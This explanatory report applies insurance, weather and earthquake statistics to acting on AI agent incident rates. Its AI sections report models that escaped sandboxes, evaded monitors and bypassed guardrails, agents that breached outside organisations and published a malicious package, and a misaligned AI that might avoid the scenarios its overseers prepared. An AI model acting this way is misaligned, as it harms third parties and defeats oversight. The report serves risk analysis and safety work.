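# Acting on aggregate AI incident rates when individual failures cannot be predicted

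## Knowing the rate without knowing the case

AI companies and their regulators can often estimate how frequently a system fails without knowing which use of it will fail next. Similarly, insurers can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year, but not which ones. In AI, this limitation matters most for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer (running commands, editing files, visiting websites) with little human supervision. A failure that is extremely rare per run (one attempt by an agent at one task) may still happen every week once a company's agents complete millions of runs.

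Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news outlet Axios on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which the companies' most advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources described models that bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites, tried to get around monitors or escaped from sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers confine an agent. Some episodes happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. The total included failed attempts, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm, although one of the cases already public was the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents.

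The total is so large mostly because Anthropic and other developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs adds up to many episodes. Mills used the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic released with the model. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 attempts, and about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000.

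The sum only illustrates the scale. The 1.5% came from adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without leaving the sandbox, so it does not apply to all of Anthropic's runs, most of which presumably gave the model no such reason to leave. The Axios total also combines at least two companies and many kinds of behaviour, so it does not reflect a single rate.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

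An incident here is an event in which an AI system causes harm or takes a seriously unauthorised action. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. By these definitions, many of the Axios episodes are near misses, and some are probably less than that. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures can occur, measured in units such as runs, conversations, users, or miles for a self-driving car. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Axios had a rough count of episodes but no matching measure of exposure, so we can infer little from its total about how dangerous any one run is.

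Choosing the exposure is difficult because the rate depends heavily on it. Anthropic investigated four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found no further cases as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or roughly one transcript in 69 million. Six of those runs came from an earlier, narrower scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The rate in that scan was one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a much higher figure. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise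 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five.

These rates do not contradict each other, because they describe different classes of case (and the bar for counting an event may have differed too). A base rate is the incident rate of a whole class, before anything is known about a particular case, so its usefulness depends on which cases the class includes. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody, which lowers the rate. In the institute's exercise, every run combined a hacking task, an open connection and no cyber safeguards. Test design can change a rate just as much. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in sandboxes that the researchers had deliberately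 weakened, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, compared with 1.5% in the Opus 5.5 experiments.

In this report, "prediction" and "forecast" have different meanings, although people often use them interchangeably. A prediction is a statement that a particular event will or will not happen in a stated place and time. A forecast is a probability, between zero and one, that such an event will happen. Someone who knows only the base rate for a class of cases can give a forecast for each case, but it will always be the same.

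### Ten million runs a month

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs a month, and one run in a million ends in a serious failure, such as the deletion of a customer's database. Multiplying the number of runs by the failure rate gives an expected 10 failures a month.

To find the chance of at least one failure, it is easiest to begin with the chance of none. If each run fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If the runs fail independently of each other, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and for small p this is very nearly e^(−np), where e is the constant 2.718... The product np is just the expected count, m. So the chance of at least one failure is

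1 − e^(−m).

This is the simplest result of the Poisson model, the standard description of how many rare, independent events occur in a period. The model gives the chance of exactly k events as e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

With m = 10, the chance of a month without any failure is about 0.000045. The company should expect such a month once in some 1,800 years. The full formula adds that the monthly count will land between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time, so even the size of the problem is fairly steady. Over smaller amounts of exposure the same rate looks very different:

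| Exposure | Runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| One customer's month | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One hour, all customers | about 13,900 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| One day, all customers | about 333,000 | 0.33 | 28% |
| One month, all customers | 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The company can therefore predict with near certainty that a serious failure will occur next month. The chance of one tomorrow is a little over one in four. Any given run is almost certainly safe, so the company has almost no basis for predicting which one will fail. An engineer who predicted before every run that it would go well would be right 999,999 times in a million but would never warn anyone of a failure.

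The formula holds only if failures are independent and the rate is constant, and AI systems fit neither condition well. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, and thousands of runs may share the same faulty set-up. Several failures with one origin are called a common-cause failure. The four incidents that Anthropic investigated seem to fit this pattern. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, a misconfiguration had left internet access open in each, and four of the seven runs attacked the same target.

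Clustering changes how failures are spread across months, even when the average stays the same. Suppose the invented company's failures came in batches of ten, with one batch a month on average. The expected monthly count would still be 10, but the chance of at least one failure in a month would drop to 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, and about one month in four would bring 20 or more failures. Months without failures would be common, so one such month would be poor evidence that anything had improved.

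### Why the next failure is hard to name

Individual failures are hard to predict partly because a language model's output is random. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random with probabilities that depend on all the text before it. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless run one time and a harmful run another. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies this source of risk by holding the prompt fixed and estimating the probability, written μ, that the model's output will have a specified bad property.

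The ideal warning signal would be the probability, at each point in a run, that the run will end in failure. Computing it means adding up all the ways the text could continue. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so even ten tokens allow about 10^47 different outputs. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal signal equals μ before the model produces its first token. Even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the model and the prompt, a forecaster would therefore start every run on that prompt with the same probability, which would settle at zero or one only as the run unfolded.

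Anthropic came across a vivid case of this. An internal research model had broken into systems belonging to companies that had nothing to do with its test. It then recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. On paper that looks like a model with a working brake. The investigators reran the model from the same point, for up to ten further actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. The original ending may have been luck. (In reruns of several steps another Claude model stood in for the real systems, so the exact percentage is softer than the conclusion.)

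Unfamiliar situations add uncertainty that does not come from random draws. The research model went looking for other systems after the test environment automatically shut down its assigned target machine after 24 hours. In all four incidents, the prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access. Even someone who understood the model perfectly could not have predicted the incidents without knowing about these human mistakes. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic has since expanded its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These tests should help with repeats of the known surprises,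 but it is less clear how much they will help with new ones.

Small chances of failure also add up over long runs. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository took nearly 1,900 actions. If an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a disastrous step at each action, a run of 1,000 actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of including one, which is the rate in the invented example.

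But real steps are not independent. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When three of its own turns came in between, it stopped in 40%. The chance of a bad step therefore depends on what came before it, which an observer who knows only the initial task does not know.

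Individual failures become easier to predict as more information about a run becomes available. When the investigators replaced the real company's name with an invented one, the research model's rate of backing off fell from 5.5% to zero. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, the rate rose to 100%. Few operators will ever have information that decisive, but they usually have some. A run with an open internet connection and an impossible task warrants a higher forecast of failure than a run that reformats a spreadsheet, and automated monitors can recognise some failures while they are under way. Operators have to make most practical decisions knowing more than the base rate but too little for a firm prediction.

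### Safeguards, monitoring and disclosure

One of those decisions for the invented company is which safeguards to buy. A safeguard that applies to every run can prevent failures without anybody knowing which runs would have failed, so the rate may be all the company needs to judge whether the safeguard is worth its price. The company also has to use the rate to judge the result. If a filter stops half the serious failures, the expected count falls from 10 a month to 5, but the chance of at least one in a month is still 99.3%, so a manager who checked only whether failures had continued would conclude that the filter was useless.

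If the company's staff can read 10,000 runs a month and pick them at random, they will come across a serious failure about once in eight years, even though ten occur every month. Human monitoring is useful here only if staff can be directed to the riskier runs, which requires forecasts that differ from one run to the next.

The company must also decide what to disclose, to whom and how soon. It cannot warn the ten customers who will be affected next month, because it does not know who they are, but it can tell all its customers, or a regulator, the rate. That rate will be based on the failures it has found so far, and others can take a long time to find. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had labelled two newly disclosed incidents "critical" but had not discovered them until months after they happened. Similarly, Anthropic's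 first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company found an incident from January only when it examined that set in August.

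## When a known rate justifies a safeguard

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI companies did. A road authority must decide whether to grit the roads without being sure on which nights ice will form. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a simple way to decide, the cost-loss model, and traces it to work by Ångström in 1922.

Suppose that gritting costs C a night and that ice on an untreated road causes a loss of L. If p is the share of nights with ice, never gritting costs an average of pL a night, compared with C for always gritting. If the authority knows p but nothing about tonight in particular, the best it can do is pick the cheaper policy and follow it every night. Gritting is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when p is greater than C/L.

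Few safeguards prevent the whole loss. If a safeguard prevents a share e of it, the average cost per case is pL without the safeguard and C + (1 − e)pL with it. The safeguard pays when

C + (1 − e)pL < pL,

which simplifies to C < epL, and therefore to

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of a protective action divided by the loss it would prevent.

This ratio is often low. Richardson lists values from studies of real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road authority with the second ratio should grit at a one-in-eight chance of ice, although the road would usually have stayed clear. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the rule to evacuating the area around Vesuvius, a calculation seismologists have also made for the Italian city of L'Aquila. Marzocchi and Woo put the cost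 of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 a person and the value of a life saved at €800,000, which they inferred from what the authorities were offering families to move away for good. These figures give a ratio of 0.01. But the eruption's flows of hot gas and ash would reach only part of the area, so they assumed that leaving would save the lives of a tenth of the evacuees (e = 0.1), which raises the threshold to 10%. They argue that confidence in an eruption is the wrong standard for calling an evacuation, though many scientists would hesitate to call for one at such odds.

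### A safeguard that covers every run

The rule does not depend on which run will fail. Suppose each of the company's n runs has its own, possibly unknown, probability of failure, p₁, p₂ and so on. The safeguard's expected net saving on run i is epᵢL − C. Over all the runs, this adds up to eL times the sum of the probabilities, minus nC. The sum of the probabilities is n times the average rate, so for a given average rate the total is the same whether the risk is spread evenly or comes entirely from one run in every hundred.

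This assumes that the safeguard works equally well on all runs. A filter that catches nearly every failure in routine runs but few in the dangerous ones may do well in testing but badly in use. In the formula, e should be the share of actual losses that the safeguard prevents.

The invented company has 10 million runs and 10 serious failures a month. If each failure costs $50,000, the company loses $500,000 a month. It can buy an automatic filter for 0.2 cents a run, or it can pay people $2 a run to review every run.

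| | Automatic filter | Human review of every run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures stopped | 60% | at most 100% |
| Monthly cost | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Monthly saving | $300,000 | at most $500,000 |
| Failure rate above which it pays | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 25,000 |

The filter would be worth buying even if the company had overestimated its failure rate tenfold. Human review would cost far more than it is worth, since even a flawless reviewer would be worth only 5 cents a run.

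However, C has to include all the safeguard's costs, and the purchase price may be the smaller part. If the filter also blocks one in a thousand harmless runs, it interrupts 10,000 of them a month. At $28 each, these interruptions cancel the net benefit of $280,000.

Predicting which runs will fail would be worth far more to the company for review than for the filter. If the company could identify the ten failing runs in advance, reviewing only those would cost $20 and save up to $500,000. Using the filter on only those runs would save less than $20,000 in fees. Prediction matters most for expensive safeguards, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Reviewing flagged runs can save more than it costs if more than one in 25,000 of them would end in a serious failure.

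The answer also depends on whose losses count. If customers absorb most of the damage and the company pays only $2,000 per failure, the filter saves the company $12,000 a month, less than it costs. It still saves the company and its customers together more than it costs. Kolt, in a law review article on "algorithmic black swans", argues that AI developers likewise have limited incentive to prevent harms to society at large, because they do not pay for them. A regulator applying the rule should therefore use the whole loss, even where the company would leave most of it out of its own calculation.

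### When failures share a cause

So far the failures have been independent. Suppose instead that they all come from shared flaws, such as a bad model update, and that a new flaw appears every 20 months on average and causes 200 failures before the company fixes it. The average is still 10 failures a month.

| | Independent failures | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Months with no failures | 0.005% | 95% |
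| Years with no failures | practically none | 55% |
| Failures in the worst month out of 20 | 16 or more | 200 or more |
| Loss in such a month | at least $800,000 | at least $10 million |

If the filter still stops 60% of failures, it saves as much on average as before, although more than half of all years would have no failures to stop. But the company would need enough money to survive a $10 million loss in a single month, a risk that the $500,000 average doesn't show.

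Insurers test for clustering by calculating the ratio of the variance of event counts to their average. The ratio is about one for independent events and 200 in the batch example. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) reports ratios between 0.97 and 1.14 for five kinds of natural hazard, including floods and bushfires, with no significant sign of clustering, so the Poisson model suits those hazards. An AI company could run the same test on its own failures, although in the batch example a year of data would probably contain no failures.

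AI failures have more reasons to occur together. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw at one of them can quickly reach every application built on its models. For example, in 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Trout and colleagues also give three reasons for less concern: each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and frequent updates give hidden flaws less time to accumulate. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, so switching providers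 may not always help.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured how much variety helps. They repeated a 1986 experiment on human programmers, this time having coding agents based on 23 models write the same missile-launch decision program in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a screening test processed the same million random inputs. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent.

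Ron and colleagues then grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Had the programs failed independently, the vote would have left fewer than one. The redundancy was clearly useful, but it prevented only about two-thirds of the failures, while assuming independence would have led to an estimate of nearly all of them.

The same problem arises if the invented company buys a second filter. The first leaves four failures a month. A second that stopped 60% of those would save another $120,000, but if it had the same blind spots as the first, it would save nothing and still cost $20,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues mathematically that adding AI monitors built on the same model does nothing about their shared blind spot, but that monitors that observe in different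 ways can cover it. Buying filters from more providers may not make them different enough. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more varied models would not remove the main cause of simultaneous failures. When the information in the market was adversarial, errors were five to seven times those with random noise alone.

### When a few losses outweigh the rest

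The average loss can mislead a company as badly as the average count. Suppose that 9,999 failures in 10,000 cost $10,000 each and the remaining one costs $400 million. The average is still almost exactly $50,000. With 120 failures a year, the large one would occur about once every 83 years on average, so the company's first ten years of records would most likely show an average loss of $10,000. Now suppose a filter that stops 60% of failures of either size costs 1 cent a run, or $100,000 a month. Going by its records, the company would expect the filter to save $60,000 a month and would turn it down, although the true expected saving is $300,000 a month.

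This is an extreme case of a heavy tail, a distribution of severity in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) explains that insurers know this pattern well because the largest claims dominate their total payments. Insurers often start with a Pareto distribution to model losses. In its simplest form, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (s/x)^α, where s is the smallest possible loss and α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. The average loss is sα/(α − 1).

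With s = $10,000 and α = 1.25, the average is again $50,000, although half of all failures cost less than about $17,400. With α = 1.1, the average more than doubles, to $110,000. After a year and 120 failures, the company's estimate of α would have a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to distinguish these two cases reliably. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average in the company's records would tend to keep rising as failures accumulated.

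Tornado damage can behave like this. The expected loss may be undefined in some locations, and methods based on averages are unstable even in others, so *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) uses the median in its payout formula. Actual losses have a maximum, since a tornado can destroy only what is in its path, but with a tail this heavy, the calculated average depends largely on the maximum the analyst assumes.

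### Pricing events that have not happened

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, combine frequency and severity in a compound Poisson model, a standard tool in insurance. Events arrive independently at an average rate λ, and each causes a loss Z drawn from some distribution of losses. The total loss over a period t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of events in the period. If losses have an average of ξ and a variance of σ², the expected total is λtξ and its variance is λt(σ² + ξ²).

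The invented company's expected loss is $500,000 a month in every version of the example, but the standard deviation differs. It is about $158,000 if every failure costs exactly $50,000 and $12.6 million if one in 10,000 costs $400 million. The model also covers the batches if each one counts as a single event costing $10 million, which gives a standard deviation of $2.2 million.

In the model, the average loss per failure is harder to estimate than the failure rate. A year of records would give the company its monthly failure rate with a standard error of about 9%. In the version with the $400 million loss, the average loss per failure is $50,000, and the standard error of an estimate from the same records would be $365,000.

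Incident records don't cover kinds of event that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those already observed, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. They want institutions to work through the unimagined ones by writing scenarios and then putting numbers on them. Their precedent is a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario also specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

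For AI, an agency would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The agency would add these estimates to those from observed events, publish the result and begin another round. In the example with the $400 million loss, the company's records account for only $100,000 of the expected monthly loss. If the underwriters judged that the large failure would happen once in 1,000 months, the agency would add the missing $400,000.

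If the underwriters said once in 100 months, they would add $4 million, and if they said once in 10,000 months, they would add $40,000. Nobody could check these answers against experience. Carpenter and colleagues treat the underwriters' mistakes about losses as random errors that cancel out. This seems generous, because underwriters who read the same scenario may all be wrong in the same direction.

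They do take one kind of bias seriously, that a frightening story may seem more probable than it is. They therefore keep the writers and underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can read about the end of the world and still give it a probability close to zero. They accept that anxious underwriters could defeat the purpose, that real attacks may set off further attacks, contrary to the Poisson assumption, and that a misaligned AI system might deliberately avoid the scenarios its overseers had prepared for.

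### Losses with no recovery

The cost-loss rule suits people who care only about their average expense over many cases, as Richardson acknowledges. Students on the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* course learn that the rule may not justify protection against an unlikely catastrophe, even one that could ruin the person deciding. For the invented company, a one-in-1,000 chance each month of losing $400 million amounts to an 11% chance of at least one such loss over ten years. A perfect safeguard costing $500,000 a month would not be justified under the rule, because the expected saving is only $400,000 a month. The owners might well want it anyway if the loss would bankrupt them.

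They could try to insure themselves, but Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. When one loss can exceed everything else an insurer covers, selling more policies no longer spreads the risk.

A defender of expected-loss reasoning would reply that the owners' L is too small, because it should include the future profits and jobs that bankruptcy would destroy. Richardson extends the model by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person concerned, so that losing everything can count for more than its value in dollars. The defender can also object to fixed limits. Some safety rules use FN curves, which plot how often accidents kill n or more people, and set a line above which the risk is intolerable. Marzocchi and Woo cite Evans's objection that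 consistent decisions require the expected value of some function of the number of deaths, which such a line does not provide. Writing about AI, Carpenter and colleagues argue that somebody's ability to imagine the end of the world is not enough to justify the most restrictive regulation.

Kolt takes the precautionary side and wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give more weight to the worst outcomes, because conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. The best argument for this side is that the expected loss from an unprecedented catastrophe is mostly guesswork. In the scenario above, the answer varied a hundredfold depending on the underwriters' guess, so whoever chooses the guess can determine the policy. Changing L does not solve this problem. A favourable long-run average also does not help the people a catastrophe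 kills.

That reply is convincing for losses that would end a company or a society, but it is a weak objection to using the rule for deleted databases. Mature industries seem to make a similar distinction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. Deciding which events are unacceptable, and how much to spend on ruling them out, still requires estimates of probability and cost. Some laws formalize that decision as a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk above which a rule requires action.

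Guarantees are harder to give for AI, as Touzet and colleagues admit, because developers do not design a model's inner workings by hand and cannot fully explain them. A company can more easily make guarantees about the model's surroundings. For example, an agent cannot delete an offline backup over the network, however often it misbehaves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends using defensive AI against irreversible, system-wide failures in this preventive way, by removing dangerous options and setting hard limits in advance.

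### From small failures to large ones

Most of the failures a company can count are small, but it can use their rate to estimate the rate of large failures if the large ones start as small ones and get worse. Suppose the invented company loses $400 million when an agent deletes a database, the backup is faulty, and the customer is very large. If one backup in 100 is faulty and one customer in 100 is that large, then one deletion in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe. The company can measure each of these rates without waiting 83 years, and halving the number of deletions should also halve the number of catastrophes. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If the flaw that deletes the database always deletes the backup too, catastrophes will be 100 times more frequent than calculated.

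When large failures happen differently from small ones, we can learn very little about them from the small ones. Knowing that ten databases are deleted each month doesn't help us estimate how likely a model is to help somebody build a biological weapon. Insurers often model ordinary and large claims separately, even within one line of business.

The incident rate and the average loss per incident can also move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, although they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the worst cases became more expensive. The notable example in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false claims by its AI search feature, which it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.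 If the rate falls by 80% and the average loss rises fivefold, the expected loss per use stays the same, so the incident rate alone cannot show whether AI is becoming safer to use.

Other industries have learned about severe failures by studying them directly. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to develop better practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from one patient in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues report that many regard this work as a major cause of the improvement. Nuclear insurers had far fewer accidents to study, yet their pricing was remarkably accurate by the 1970s. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to the insurers' own engineers and to extensive plant inspections.

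## How earthquake practice acts on rates

Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from, and earthquake engineers often have even fewer large events. According to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the more active faults around the Italian city of L'Aquila produce a large earthquake every 500 to 2,000 years on average, while instruments have recorded earthquakes for only about a century. The report comes from an international commission that the Italian government appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. People planning a new hospital have to decide how strong it should be even though nobody can predict when the next large earthquake will come.

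### From faults to a rate of shaking

In the 1960s, seismologists often described the earthquake hazard at a site with a single number, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. The engineer Allin Cornell argued in 1968 that such numbers were poorly defined, and that seismologists would probably make them more cautious for more important projects. *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) quotes his alternative. Seismologists would estimate how often each source produces earthquakes, and engineers, who know what added strength costs, would decide how strong to make a structure. Cornell's method became probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which governments now use for national hazard maps, building codes and nuclear safety rules.

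Analysts begin by identifying the faults and regions that could shake the site, using records of past earthquakes, geology and satellite measurements of how the ground is deforming. They then estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size, usually with the Gutenberg-Richter relation:

log₁₀ N = a − bM.

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or greater, a reflects how active the source is, and b determines how quickly larger earthquakes become rarer. In most places b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. In such places, about one in 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more reaches magnitude 6. Analysts can therefore use small earthquakes, which are common, to estimate the rate of large ones, even where nobody has recorded a large one.

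Next comes a ground-motion model, a formula fitted to past recordings that gives the probability of each level of shaking at a given distance from an earthquake of a given magnitude. Multiplying each earthquake's yearly rate by its chance of shaking the site harder than some level x, and adding up the results, gives the yearly rate of exceeding x:

λ(x) = Σ νᵢ × P(shaking > x, given earthquake i).

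Here νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquake type i, and the sum covers every combination of source, magnitude and distance. Consider an invented site near a fault with a = 4 and b = 1, and further away from a second fault that produces an earthquake of about magnitude 8 every 250 years:

| Earthquake | Number a year | Chance of exceeding x at the site | Times a year that x is exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
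| Near fault, magnitude 5 to 6 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.00036 |
| Near fault, magnitude 6 to 7 | 0.009 | 8% | 0.00072 |
| Near fault, magnitude 7 or more | 0.001 | 50% | 0.00050 |
| Distant fault, about magnitude 8 | 0.004 | 13% | 0.00052 |
| Total | | | 0.0021 |

No single kind of earthquake accounts for most of the risk, so a designer who planned only for the worst one would miss most of it. Repeating the sum for other levels of x gives a hazard curve for the site, and repeating it for many sites gives a hazard map.

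The top of the magnitude range is the least certain part. Each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy but only ten times fewer earthquakes, so the largest earthquakes release most of the energy. In terms of the Pareto distribution used for insurance losses, α is about 0.67, and the average energy would be infinite if the relation held at every magnitude. The relation must break down somewhere, and in worldwide data from 1977 to 2000, earthquakes above about magnitude 7.7 were rarer than it implies. Analysts have to choose where this decline begins for each source, usually with data on very few large earthquakes.

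### From return periods to building strength

The invented site exceeds x about once in 476 years on average. Engineers call this average interval the return period, T. If the events follow the Poisson model, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

p = 1 − e^(−50/T), so T = −50 / ln(1 − p).

Hazard maps most often show the shaking that has a 10% or a 2% chance of happening in 50 years. These chances correspond to return periods of about 475 and 2,475 years. The term "return period" can mislead people into expecting a schedule. The "475-year" shaking has a 37% chance of not happening in any given 475 years, and it can also happen twice in a decade.

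Building codes turn this shaking into a required strength. US codes used to start from the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. But two cities with the same shaking at that level can have different risks, because even rarer shaking may be much stronger in one than in the other. ASCE 7, the engineering standard that US codes follow, now targets about a 1% chance that a building will collapse in 50 years. It assumes that a building designed to the standard has a 10% chance of collapsing if shaking reaches the mapped level.

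The calculation adds up the chance of collapse over all levels of shaking. Suppose that the mapped level has a 2% chance in 50 years, and that shaking twice as strong is four times rarer:

| Strongest shaking, compared with the mapped level | Chance in 50 years | Chance of collapse at that shaking | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to one times | 6% | 3% | 0.18% |
| One to two times | 1.5% | 24% | 0.36% |
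| Two to four times | 0.38% | 67% | 0.25% |
| More than four times | 0.12% | 95% | 0.12% |
| Total | | | about 0.9% |

This city roughly meets the target. If the total were 2%, the mapmakers would raise the mapped level, and new buildings would have to be stronger. Engineers take two-thirds of the mapped level as the design acceleration, because buildings that follow the code usually have strength to spare. They then divide it by a factor for how far the structure can bend without breaking. The factor is 8 for a low building with a very flexible steel frame. If the design acceleration equals that of gravity, the frame must withstand a sideways force of one-eighth of the building's weight.

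A code like this covers every new building, just as the invented company's filter covers all of its runs. People chose the 1% target rather than deriving it from the hazard analysis, and a society that valued lives or construction costs differently could choose another.

### Forecasts for the coming days

A long-term map uses a constant rate of earthquakes, but earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. The number of aftershocks a day falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first shock, so the tenth day has about a tenth as many as the first. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 10% of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or above between 1980 and 2019 were followed within 60 days by a larger one nearby.

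Seismologists long hoped to go further and predict individual earthquakes. By 1994 an international panel had reviewed 40 proposed warning signs, rejected 31 and put only five on a preliminary list of significant ones. Regular timing has not helped much either. A stretch of the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, California, had ruptured six times since 1857, about every 22 years. The US Geological Survey was 95% confident that the next earthquake there would come before January 1993, but it came in 2004.

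When an earthquake cannot be predicted, even a good forecast may offer little, as L'Aquila, Italy, showed in 2009. Small earthquakes became more frequent there in January, and one of magnitude 4.1 struck on March 30. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed over 300 people. Italy's hazard map already placed the city in one of the country's most dangerous zones. Jordan and colleagues report calculations for the day before the disaster, made afterwards with a standard model of how earthquakes trigger each other. The chance of such an earthquake was 5 to 25 times its long-term level in a wide area around the city, and about 100 times that level close to the small earthquakes. Even there, it was well below 1% for the day.

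The long-term chance of a large earthquake is so low that it stays small even after a huge increase. If a fault produces a large earthquake once in 1,000 years, the chance on an average day is one in 365,000. A thousandfold increase, about the largest that short-term forecasts give, would raise it to 0.27%. Jordan (2013), in *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*, adds that the chance rarely passes a few per cent even over days or weeks.

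An authority could turn such forecasts into predictions by raising an alarm whenever the chance passes some threshold. If the daily chance never exceeds 1%, at least 99 in 100 one-day alarms will be false, and a threshold high enough to avoid these false alarms will miss nearly every earthquake. Reacting only to small earthquakes would also miss most large ones. Over about 60 years, only six of 26 major earthquakes in Italy followed one of magnitude 4.0 to 5.4 within three days and 10 kilometres.

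The commission therefore recommended publishing the probabilities regularly from an official source and testing the models continuously against later earthquakes. It also recommended that authorities decide in advance, by weighing costs and benefits, which probabilities trigger each level of alert. Jordan also wants to separate the scientists' job of estimating the hazard from the authorities' job of deciding what to do, much as Cornell had wanted for engineers. These roles were not clearly separated during the L'Aquila crisis, which contributed to a criminal trial.

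Few countries have followed this advice in full. Italy has produced weekly forecasts, including expected losses, since 2013. But Mizrahi and colleagues report that only authorised staff could see them until recently, when regional governments gained access. New Zealand has published forecasts since 2010. The United States publishes them after large earthquakes, and most other countries estimate only long-term probabilities.

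### Was evacuation worth its cost?

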